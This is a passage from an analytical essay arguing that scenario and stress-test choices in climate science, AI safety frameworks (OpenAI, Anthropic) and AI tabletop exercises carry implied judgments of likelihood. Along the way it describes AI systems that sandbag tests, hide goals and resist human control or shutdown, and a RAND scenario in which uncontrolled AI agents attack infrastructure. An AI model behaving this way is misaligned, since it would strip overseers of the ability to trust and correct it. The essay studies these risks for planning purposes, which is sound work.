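An outsider would still struggle to work out an implied probability. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgment, and they judge the scenarios on the assumption that climate change does no damage to society or ecosystems, so that other researchers can add the damage later without counting it twice. This assumption matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest. Any probability an outsider inferred for that scenario would therefore apply to a world without climate damage.

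A critic writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, argued that without a formal assessment of plausibility, the "highest plausible scenario" depends on unknown factors. The critic also claimed that RCP8.5 had never been plausible, whereas Van Vuuren and colleagues say that emissions that high became implausible. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody published a likelihood at the start to compare with the evidence now.

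The US president also treated a scenario as a forecast when he posted that a UN climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (post reported in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*).

Dropping the scenario doesn't rule out the warming that people associated with it. The new High scenario leads to almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100 on central estimates. But according to *Scenarios for CMIP7* (2026), an explainer from the scenario modelling consortium IAMC, warming could still exceed 4°C because how the climate will respond is uncertain. A planner who worries about 4°C needs to know the combined probability of all the ways to reach it.

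Deep uncertainty is therefore a good reason to give a wide range instead of a single figure, and sometimes the range will be too wide to be useful. But it doesn't show that designers can choose the most extreme scenario without judging likelihood. The experts who designed the scenarios in this case declined to give probabilities but still relied on a judgment of likelihood.

### Plausible as consistent with what is known

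Another defence is that designers rule out some events by checking whether they are consistent with what is known, not how often they happen. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can give probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can only say what is possible. Betz thinks scientists can't reliably give probabilities for some systems, including the global climate, so they need a method for working out what is possible and what the worst case is. Betz (2015) calls a statement "seriously possible" if it is consistent with everything in our background knowledge.

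Some scenarios can be excluded without a probability judgment. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, says that readers can easily discount the sudden deep freeze in the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. A scientist who rules out the freeze because it would break the laws of physics hasn't judged how often it happens.

Katzav makes the fullest recent case for using possibilities instead of probabilities. Climate models may agree only because they share assumptions, though scientists often treat agreement as a sign that a prediction is likely. Modellers try to build the best model they can, and nobody designs the whole group of models to cover every way the climate might behave. Around 2010, for example, models could simulate a collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents only if modellers added about ten times the best estimate of the fresh water that caused past collapses. Scientists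 knew this flaw affected the predictions but not by how much, so any probability based on the models was unreliable to an unknown degree.

He also argues that a low probability is a poor way to express ignorance. Scientists know that supervolcanoes exist and rarely erupt, so they can reasonably give an eruption this century a low probability. They don't yet know whether tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse and raise sea levels substantially by 2100. If they gave both events a probability of 0.1%, readers would not see that the first figure is based on a record of eruptions and the second on limited and conflicting evidence.

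But possibility is hard to define. Katzav argues that a definition is too loose if it admits anything we can't rule out. A six-year-old who knows little about computers, for example, can't rule out that the child next door hacked his offline Minecraft world while the computer was off. Katzav considers Betz's definition too strict because no study can check a prediction against everything scientists know. Katzav's own definition requires that nobody knows that the event won't happen, and that the event is consistent with at least approximately correct knowledge of how the relevant part of the world works. In practice, this means showing that something like the known mechanisms could cause the event.

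Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, replies that scientists who report only possibilities understate what they know. Climate models have flaws, but they have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature well since the 1970s, and they may show which outcomes are more likely even if they can't give precise probabilities. He compares the use of possibilities to rounding. A scientist may round the final answer to avoid false precision, but if she rounds at every step, she may end up far from the truth. Katzav accepts that the models have had successes, but says scientists usually can't tell what those successes imply about the predictions that matter. They disagree mainly about whether past success justifies even rough probabilities, and the answer may differ between predictions.

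Even if Katzav is right about climate models, his definition doesn't help much with choosing a stress scenario. The supervisor of the invented mortgage lender could show how a supervolcanic eruption might cause a 90% fall in house prices, using only mechanisms that scientists understand. The event meets his definition, but she wouldn't make the lender hold capital against it. If her reason is that such eruptions are too rare, she has judged how often they happen.

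Katzav's account allows for this kind of second step. He says people should sometimes take real events seriously "if only to decide that they can be lived with". He also notes that people informally rank some possibilities as more remote than others, although the formal theory treats all full possibilities as equal.

The formal theory has another drawback for planners. It gives each event a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and the possibility that at least one of several events happens is simply the highest of their separate degrees:

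Π(*A* or *B*) = the larger of Π(*A*) and Π(*B*).

In possibility theory, an event is only as possible as the most possible way it could happen. This is useful when ten climate models agree only because they share assumptions, since their agreement doesn't make the prediction any more possible. But suppose a ferry could sink in ten independent ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Its chance of sinking that year is about 1 in 100, and its owner needs to know that. Possibility theory gives a ferry with ten fully possible ways to sink the same score as a ferry with one.

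Scenario planners also disagree about using probabilities. The oil company Shell avoided them in its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s because they require a complete list of non-overlapping outcomes, which its planners thought nobody could write for the distant future. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of both words and argue that planners should stop treating them as alternatives and consider combining them. *Understanding "plausibility"* finds no consensus on what plausibility means, and distinguishes using it to limit which scenarios to consider from using it to help people anticipate the future. The thesis about implied probability applies only to the first use.

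So the consistency argument narrows the thesis. A designer who leaves out the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs because nobody has established the mechanism has not judged it rare. Nobody can infer a minimum frequency from her choice, and the collapse may turn out to be more common than some events she included. But few designers could choose the size of a shock this way, because consistency with what is known rules out so little. Estimates of physical limits can also be wrong. American engineers tried for decades to find the limit on rainfall, and storms exceeded some of their estimates.

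### Choosing without probabilities

Some decision methods don't use probabilities. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst result is least bad, much as Brown and Cox recommended for defence against attackers. Under minimax regret, she compares each result with the best she could have achieved in the same circumstances. The difference is her regret, and she picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

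Suppose a coastal town has to choose between no sea wall, a low wall and a high wall. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage for different rises in sea level, in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Choice | 0.5 m | 0.75 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (40) |
| Low wall | 20 (20) | 20 (0) | 60 (0) |
| High wall | 70 (70) | 70 (50) | 70 (10) |

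If the sea rises by a metre and the town has no wall, it pays £100 million when it could have paid £60 million, so its regret is £40 million. The low wall has the lowest worst-case cost, £60 million, and the lowest maximum regret, £20 million. The town would therefore choose it under either method, without estimating any probabilities.

Now someone on the council asks about a rise of two metres.

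| Choice | Cost (and regret) at 2 m | Worst cost overall | Maximum regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 400 (310) | 400 | 310 |
| Low wall | 300 (210) | 300 | 210 |
| High wall | 90 (0) | 90 | 70 |

The town now chooses the high wall under both methods. The costs in the first table haven't changed, and nobody has said that a two-metre rise is likely. The decision changed only because the town added one more possibility to the table.

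Experts disagree about the highest sea-level rise such a table should include. Le Cozannet and colleagues, whose 2017 study Katzav discusses, found estimates of the maximum rise by 2100 of 1.5, 2 and 5 metres. A town that used maximin might build a low wall, build a high one or move inland, depending on which estimate it accepted.

Both methods also treat every possibility in the table alike, however likely it is. If the town minimised its average cost instead, the high wall would be worth building only if the chance of a two-metre rise was at least 4.5%, or as much as 19% if the alternative was a rise of 0.75 metres or less. At 1%, the low wall would be cheaper on average. Under maximin, a two-metre rise determines the decision whether its chance is 50% or one in a million, if someone has put it in the table. What goes in the table therefore matters more than it would if the town used probabilities.

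A town that uses maximin isn't trying to minimise its average cost, so its choice of the high wall doesn't show that it thinks a two-metre rise has at least a 4.5% chance. But the town still has to explain why the table stops at two metres rather than five. It might say, as Katzav would, that nobody has established how a five-metre rise could happen by 2100. If it says that five metres is too far-fetched, it has made a judgment of likelihood.

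Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed, relies less on a single worst case. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the aim as managing uncertainty through the choice of action rather than relying on science to remove it. The chapter uses the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. Workman and colleagues (2021) propose a five-stage version for climate policy, partly because conventional models have depended so heavily on large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

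Suppose the town's analysts test the low wall against thousands of combinations of sea level and storms, and find that it does badly mainly when the sea rises by more than about 1.2 metres. They then suggest building the low wall on stronger foundations, so that the town can raise it later. This costs £5 million more than the ordinary low wall in each of the first three cases, but cuts the total cost of a two-metre rise from £300 million to £110 million. Its maximum regret is £25 million, compared with £70 million for the high wall.

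The stronger foundations lower the average cost if the chance of a two-metre rise is more than about 2.6%. The council doesn't need to agree on a probability, because members who think the chance is 5% and members who think it is 30% can vote for the same wall. The method's greatest strength is that planners can often make a good decision with much less knowledge than a full probability distribution requires. But a member who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 should vote against the stronger foundations, so the council still needs a rough view of the likelihood.

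If one option were the cheapest at every sea-level rise from zero to five metres, a town could choose it without any view about which rise was more likely. Such cases limit the thesis, but they are probably uncommon when protection is expensive, because a town that pays for protection it never needs will usually wish it had spent less.

### What the exercise is for

Some scenario planners would say that this criticism misunderstands what they do. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, advise companies to develop several plausible scenarios to get better at coping with uncertainty, rather than try to predict the future. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, sets out the similar argument that scenarios are meant to help managers imagine alternatives instead of extending past trends. Managers who ask which scenario is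 most likely may prepare for that one and ignore the rest.

Millett also describes the opposing view, that planners can use probabilities if they are open about basing them on assumptions, imagination and expert judgment. He recommends using probabilities in some circumstances but not others. One argument against using them is that managers should treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. But treating scenarios as equally likely is also a judgment about probability, and a strong one if one of the scenarios is extreme.

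The argument from purpose is most convincing for drills. A city could rehearse an invasion from Mars and discover that its fire service and hospitals use incompatible radios. That discovery would be just as useful as if the exercise had been about a train crash. The scenario only has to put people under the right kind of pressure, so it doesn't have to be plausible, let alone have a known frequency.

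Likelihood still matters somewhat when choosing a drill. If hospital staff can spare one day a year, they should probably practise something they may have to do, or something that teaches skills they can use elsewhere. But training takes few resources, so the organisers' choice is only weak evidence of how likely they think the event is.

Climate modellers have a similar use for extreme scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues want their scenarios to serve climate scientists, researchers in other fields and policymakers. A scientist who wants to know how ocean currents respond to strong warming may learn more from a scenario with very high emissions than from a likely one. The AEI critic, who thought RCP8.5 should never have been the focus of research, accepted that extreme scenarios are useful in modelling. But a harbour authority deciding whether to build a sea wall to withstand the same scenario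 would need to know whether the scenario was likely enough to justify the cost.

The same scenario can also serve both purposes in one organisation. Without needing to know how often housing crashes happen, the mortgage lender's staff could use the crash to practise contacting borrowers who fall behind. The frequency matters when the supervisor uses the scenario to order the lender to find £50 million of capital, because the lender has to pay for that capital every year whether or not house prices fall.

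An exercise can turn from one kind into the other after it ends. Suppose the city's emergency planners ask the council for £3 million to replace the radios. The council can ignore the chance of an invasion from Mars, but to decide whether the radios are worth the money, it needs some idea of how often fires, floods and train crashes will require the fire service and the hospitals to talk to each other.

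## Plausibility tests in AI safety frameworks and laws

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, face spending decisions like the council's. Better security and slower releases are expensive, so a company must decide which dangers justify them. Many companies publish safety frameworks, which list the harms they watch for and what they will do if a model could help cause one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

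OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Document | Size of harm | Words about likelihood | Who decides |
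|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Plausible", "significantly increased likelihood" | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | OpenAI, advised by the same group |
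| Anthropic | "The most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence | "Plausible", "significantly more likely" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

None of these definitions includes a probability.

### A pathway with no minimum frequency

Under its own policy, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it passes five tests:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
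- **Measurable.** OpenAI can find or build tests for the capabilities that would make the harm possible.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible account of how the harm would happen reaches the size in the table.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People suffer the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

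OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The first test resembles Katzav's definition of a real possibility because it requires a mechanism rather than a frequency. A danger with a one-in-a-billion chance could pass it, so "plausible" sets no minimum frequency here.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI uses "plausible" in its other sense. The policy applies to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Every frontier model OpenAI plans to release qualifies, but an incremental update qualifies only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Any update could conceivably reach such a level, so OpenAI must be excluding some because it thinks they probably won't.

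Because of the "net new" test, OpenAI also cannot count past events, as one can with recessions. It tracks only harms that nobody could have caused without frontier AI, so there is little or no historical record of them. OpenAI acknowledges that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

A danger can fail the tests for reasons unrelated to likelihood. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list for further research, partly because a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which makes an attack less likely. It also moved them because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that restriction is unrelated to how likely an attack is. The same list includes models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, because OpenAI considered its account of that danger too immature.

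In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the policy covers only specific, measurable dangers that pass every test. The objection is strong, since being unmeasurable doesn't make a danger less likely. The research list partly addresses it, but OpenAI hasn't set capability thresholds for the dangers on that list.

### More likely than what?

For each danger it tracks, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, called High and Critical. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI describes the resulting risk as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, which is a judgment about their frequency, though only in relative terms.

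An AI model might double the yearly chance of an attack that would cause $50 billion in damage. The model adds $1 billion a year in expected damage if the chance was originally 1 in 50, but only $10 million if it was 1 in 5,000. A safeguard that removes the whole increase for $100 million a year is worth buying only in the first case.

OpenAI can release a model that reaches High only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not stating a level of assurance. Under the wording "sufficiently minimize", one executive could approve a release with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster while another insisted on 1 in a million,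 and both could say they were following the policy.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, partly because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest security to work on Astra before it was sure the model met the threshold. It had also paused some training for two weeks, and it estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

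OpenAI says it has treated other models the same way when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed a threshold. So OpenAI doesn't need much confidence that a model has a dangerous capability before it acts. But the probability that a model has the capability is different from the probability that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe.

Outsiders can't work out the second probability from what OpenAI spent either, because the company was also tightening its controls in response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it was still applying the existing Critical threshold to Astra in September.

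### Harm sizes and foreseeability in law

OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but its legal document covers much smaller harms. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 people, the framework starts at a harm 40 times as large as the 50 deaths in the legal document. If the frequency of such events follows a power law with α equal to 1.5, events above the smaller size are about 250 times as common as events above the larger one. The comparison is rough, because the framework also counts grave injuries. But it shows that a regulator can greatly change the implied frequency by changing the size of the harm, without changing the wording about likelihood.

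The limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion applies to a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 5,000 frauds of $1 million each in a year, the victims would lose $5 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit. Farmer's limit line for reactor accidents had a similar weakness.

"Foreseeable" is as ambiguous as "plausible". It could mean that someone can describe in advance how the harm would happen, or that the harm is likely enough for a careful company to plan for it. On the first reading, a company that publishes a detailed account of a danger has arguably shown that the danger is foreseeable, however unlikely it is. "Material" might exclude the least likely dangers, but it sets no probability cutoff.

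The EU code goes further by asking companies for risk scenarios and for estimates of probability and severity. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for safety frameworks based mainly on the code, with separate headings for identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether to accept it. A company that follows this order still has to say how likely the harm is after it has chosen a scenario.

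OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. Loss of control includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. Where practicable, OpenAI expresses its estimates as tiers, but the tiers describe what a model can do, so outsiders can't tell how probable OpenAI judged the harm to be. The second tier for biological weapons, for example, repeats the High capability threshold in OpenAI's own policy almost word for word.

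OpenAI's legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own policy because persuasion didn't meet the criteria for severe harm, and it prefers to handle the danger with other rules and by monitoring how people use its models. Neither decision shows how likely OpenAI thinks harmful manipulation is.

### Anthropic's benchmarks

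Among novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned with those whose consequences could be at least as bad as COVID-19's. This comparison gives readers a clear idea of severity but little idea of frequency, because the record of natural pandemics doesn't show how often someone would release an engineered disease.

Anthropic also describes the attackers it has in mind. For novel weapons, it assumes a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes, and says it focuses on teams that would be realistic for real-world threats. Deciding which teams are realistic involves a judgment about likelihood, as does deciding which attackers a nuclear plant must be able to repel.

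Some of Anthropic's other benchmarks include figures for cost or speed, but the policy describes likelihood only in words. One threshold is for AI that can replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress also meets this threshold if it is "plausible" that automated research accounts for much of the increase. For the first two thresholds, which concern weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

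Anthropic says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a reasonable argument for flexible tests, but a weaker one for not saying how much risk would be too much. A company can set a limit on the chance of a catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000, before it knows how to measure that chance.

Anthropic's policy ranks the likelihood of sabotage by AI systems without using numbers. The lowest level of concern that calls for a response is when it is "merely plausible" that a model could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At that level, developers may need only a simple argument for safety, based mainly on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects them to rely more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the model behaves.

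Anthropic also commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it compares their expected values, that judgment implies a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose a release would bring $5 billion in net benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The release is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe.

Anthropic may also argue that its own models add little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. If a decision relies heavily on that argument, the two executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body in Anthropic's governance) must all approve it. They still don't have to state a probability.

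### Adding up "unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judges likelihood more explicitly. One of its main claims is that it is "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour widely and that the company hasn't noticed. A model is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers intended.

Four arguments support this claim. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and, separately, on its tests of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with deliberately harmful training and, separately, on a review of the training it actually used.

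How much these arguments add up to depends on how far they overlap. Suppose someone starts with no view either way, at 50%. Suppose also that each "unlikely" argument would bring her down to 20% on its own, and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 30%. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and 3 to 7. If the arguments use independent evidence, she can multiply the odds:

¼ × ¼ × 3/7 × 3/7 ≈ 0.011,

which is a probability of about 1.1%. If all four arguments rest on the same evidence, she should stay at about 20%.

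The report also calls it "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment. If that means 60%, there is a 0.5% to 8% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail against it. These figures are invented, and Anthropic may mean something quite different. But to judge how worried to be, readers need to know what probabilities the words stand for and how independent the arguments are.

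### What a test result measures

Companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by testing it. Suppose the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that a model finished a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 runs. The 60% is a conditional probability, like the share of borrowers who default in a housing crash. It is the chance that the attack succeeds if someone attempts it with this model in this setting, and it doesn't measure how often people will try.

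To get from the test to a frequency of disasters, an analyst needs at least three more figures. Let *N* be the number of groups a year that try to use the model to attack a large company's network, *a* the share that get past the model's safeguards, *q* the chance that an attack then succeeds, and *h* the share of successful attacks that do at least $1 billion of damage. The frequency of such disasters is

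λ = *N* × *a* × *q* × *h*.

If 200 groups try each year, 10% of them get past the safeguards, 60% of those succeed, and one success in 1,000 does that much damage, then λ is 0.012 disasters a year, or about one every 83 years.

Ten runs are too few to measure *q* precisely. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%, which gives a return period of 57 to 192 years. But the number of attempts may be far less certain. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the return period ranges from about 8 to 830 years, and more runs of the test would not narrow that range.

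The simulation may also differ from a real attack. The model may do worse against a real company if the simulation has no staff watching for intruders. It may do better if attackers have better tools than the testers, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. OpenAI also worries about sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use.

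Some attacks that use the model would have succeeded without it. If half would have, the model adds only 10 percentage points to the success rate, and one extra disaster in 500 years. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is meant to isolate this increase. But a more capable model may also attract more attackers. If the number of groups rises from 200 to 1,000, disasters become five times as frequent, even though the test result hasn't changed.

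### Working back from an acceptable risk

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies decide explicitly how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set their capability thresholds. They still thought companies should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure reliably than risks.

The formula above can be run backwards to do this. Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than one $1 billion disaster in 1,000 years, a frequency of 0.001 a year. With 200 groups, 10% of them past the safeguards and one success in 1,000 doing that much damage, *N* × *a* × *h* is 0.02. The largest acceptable increase in the success rate is then

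0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.05,

or five percentage points. The company now has a reason for its capability threshold, and someone who disagrees with the threshold can say which figure is wrong.

But the answer depends heavily on those figures. If the safeguards stop 99% of the groups instead of 90%, the acceptable increase is 50 percentage points. If 2,000 groups try instead of 200, it is 0.5 percentage points.

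Even a known limit can be hard to test. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55%, a company would need about 1,600 attempts with the model and another 1,600 without it. It could automate the attempts with the model, but those without it may require people.

Quantitative models of AI risk are longer versions of this calculation, and their builders often have to fill gaps in the data with expert judgment. Critics object that the results look more precise than the guesses behind them, and that attackers may change their behaviour once a model or its safeguards change. The example supports both objections, so a company should be wary of any decision that depends on one end of the range of estimates.

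A company that sets its capability threshold without doing the calculation faces the same uncertainty. If it chose five percentage points, it could be accepting a risk of one extra disaster in 100 years or one in 10,000 years, depending on the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards.

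## AI tabletop exercises and published AI scenarios

Governments and research groups also prepare for dangers from AI by writing scenarios and acting them out. In a tabletop exercise, people play officials or executives and discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis. The organisers rarely attach a probability to the crisis, and many say their scenarios are not predictions. But some have published how they chose their premises, so we can check whether those choices involved judgments of likelihood.

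### Choosing five futures out of 32

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that UK departments can test their policies against. In the least disruptive, Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 and organisations give AI systems little autonomy. In the fastest, Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost every mental task from 2029, and the leading system has hidden goals that lead it to resist human control. The Office says the scenarios "are not predictions" and that estimating their likelihood was outside the report's scope.

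The Office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It picked five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become, and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It threw out the "implausible or incoherent" ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Office added a sixth uncertainty, rewrote every scenario and replaced one.

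A scenario can be implausible without being incoherent. A future in which hardly any business uses AI, yet AI replaces most office workers, is incoherent and can be rejected without judging its likelihood. A future in which every country has equal access to the most powerful AI is possible but seems unlikely. The Office's account of its method doesn't show how many of the 19 rejected combinations were incoherent and how many were only implausible, so most of the rejections, or very few, may have rested on judgments of likelihood.

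The 2026 edition contains clearer probability judgments. The Office replaced a scenario named AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, explaining that Slow Burn better reflects how AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It gave Slow Burn the "lowest plausible level of adoption". It also advises departments to consider "low probability, high impact events" as shocks on top of the five scenarios, which suggests that it doesn't see the scenarios themselves as such events.

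The Office's lower limit on progress is the most revealing choice, because another organisation set it differently. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They too say these are not predictions, and they assign no probabilities because the future of AI is so uncertain. In their lowest scenario, AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as it was in late 2025, whereas in the Office's lowest it is still "substantially more capable" than in 2026.

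The Office listed as a key finding that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". This is a forecast, and it excludes a stall, which the OECD paper put at the bottom of its range. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, so the Office had evidence of several more months of rapid progress, but progress up to June 2026 doesn't rule out a stall in 2027.

Hobbs and colleagues included a scenario if the evidence was "insufficient to discount" it, which resembles the consistency tests that Betz and Katzav proposed for climate science. The test didn't require them to rank the scenarios. Taken literally, though, it would also admit a future in which AI gets worse, perhaps because a war destroys the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced chips. None of the four scenarios describes such a decline. Hobbs and colleagues may have thought it too unlikely, or they may have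 wanted to write only about different rates of progress.

Organisers can choose scenarios for reasons other than plausibility. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an explosion in machine intelligence. The Centre says it chose them "not only for plausibility" but also to be varied and provoke thought. If a scenario was chosen partly to provoke thought, its inclusion is weaker evidence of how likely the Centre considers it.

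People who use published scenarios make a further selection from them. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three Government Office for Science scenarios in which AI becomes highly capable. It reasoned that the health system needed to consider how to use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. But a plan that works with very capable AI may not work with less capable AI. A hospital that expected AI to do most of its paperwork by 2030 could be short of staff in a scenario with less capable AI, such as Slow Burn.

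The Government Office for Science wants departments to treat the scenarios as a shared baseline for long-term planning, although it labels the report "not a statement of policy" and doesn't use the scenarios to recommend particular spending or rules. Later decisions may therefore depend on which futures the Office left out in 2026, even though nobody will have weighed the consequences of leaving them out.

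### An attack by uncontrolled agents

RAND, an American research organisation, rehearses crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can. Girven, a member of the team, reported that it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. A web page on RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes the games as "simulating plausible crises".

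*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public account of one scenario. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025. The players, who included current and former officials, acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that nobody controls. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

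Smith and colleagues say they chose this premise because people regularly discuss loss of control over AI as a national security risk and often describe its potential size as "very large", although it is unclear how it would happen. That is mainly an argument from severity, which can't be the whole reason, because the harm from a large asteroid hitting the Earth would also be very large. RAND chose AI partly because it considers AGI "technically credible". It also set the crisis only 12 to 18 months ahead and asked players to assume that technology and politics would have changed little. The team didn't have to give a probability to make these choices, but the choices make sense only if the team thought the danger was more than a remote possibility.

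Smith and colleagues state one likelihood openly. They think the United States is more likely to develop its AGI policy in response to crises than in advance, and they give this as a reason for running the exercises.

The players found that the right response depended on who had attacked. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks, and they couldn't prepare for war with China while asking for its help. Before such a crisis, they wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure with backups, and a detailed response plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes a participant in another simulation who complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for the crises he had faced.

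Findings like these don't depend on how likely the crisis is. But Smith and colleagues also present the players' wishes as potential areas for investment. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals from another RAND exercise, including better biological surveillance and more intelligence gathering. As with the radios after the city's imaginary Martian invasion, officials need some idea of how often they would use each item before deciding whether to buy it.

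The players described some measures, such as hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, as "no-regret" because they would help no matter who had carried out the attack. This reasoning deals with uncertainty about who the attacker is, but not about whether anyone will attack.

Exercises also produce findings about how people behave. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), its developers reported that a race between companies "generally emerges" and that governments which think they are losing sometimes turn to military action. "Generally" describes a share of games, which indicates how likely a real race is only if players behave much as real leaders would and the rules don't push them into a race.

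### A game with dice and a forecast with dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop game based on its report AI 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler says that about a dozen people take roles such as the US president, and each half-hour round covers a few months. AI progresses at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was bad for humanity because the AI would put its own survival first if it had to choose.

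The pace is a stated assumption, and Adler says the aim is to understand rapid AI development "if it does happen". The dice add an explicit conditional probability, which the other exercises lack. If four faces of a six-sided die gave the AI dangerous values, the game would be using a two-thirds chance of that outcome, given AI progress this fast. The designers might have picked the odds to make a good game rather than to express their beliefs, but players can at least see the number and question it.

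Unlike the scenario sets, AI 2027 is a forecast. It describes self-improving AI leading to superhuman AI by the end of 2027, followed by two possible endings. Its authors publish their forecasts and later grade them against events, which is possible because the forecasts include dates and measurable quantities.

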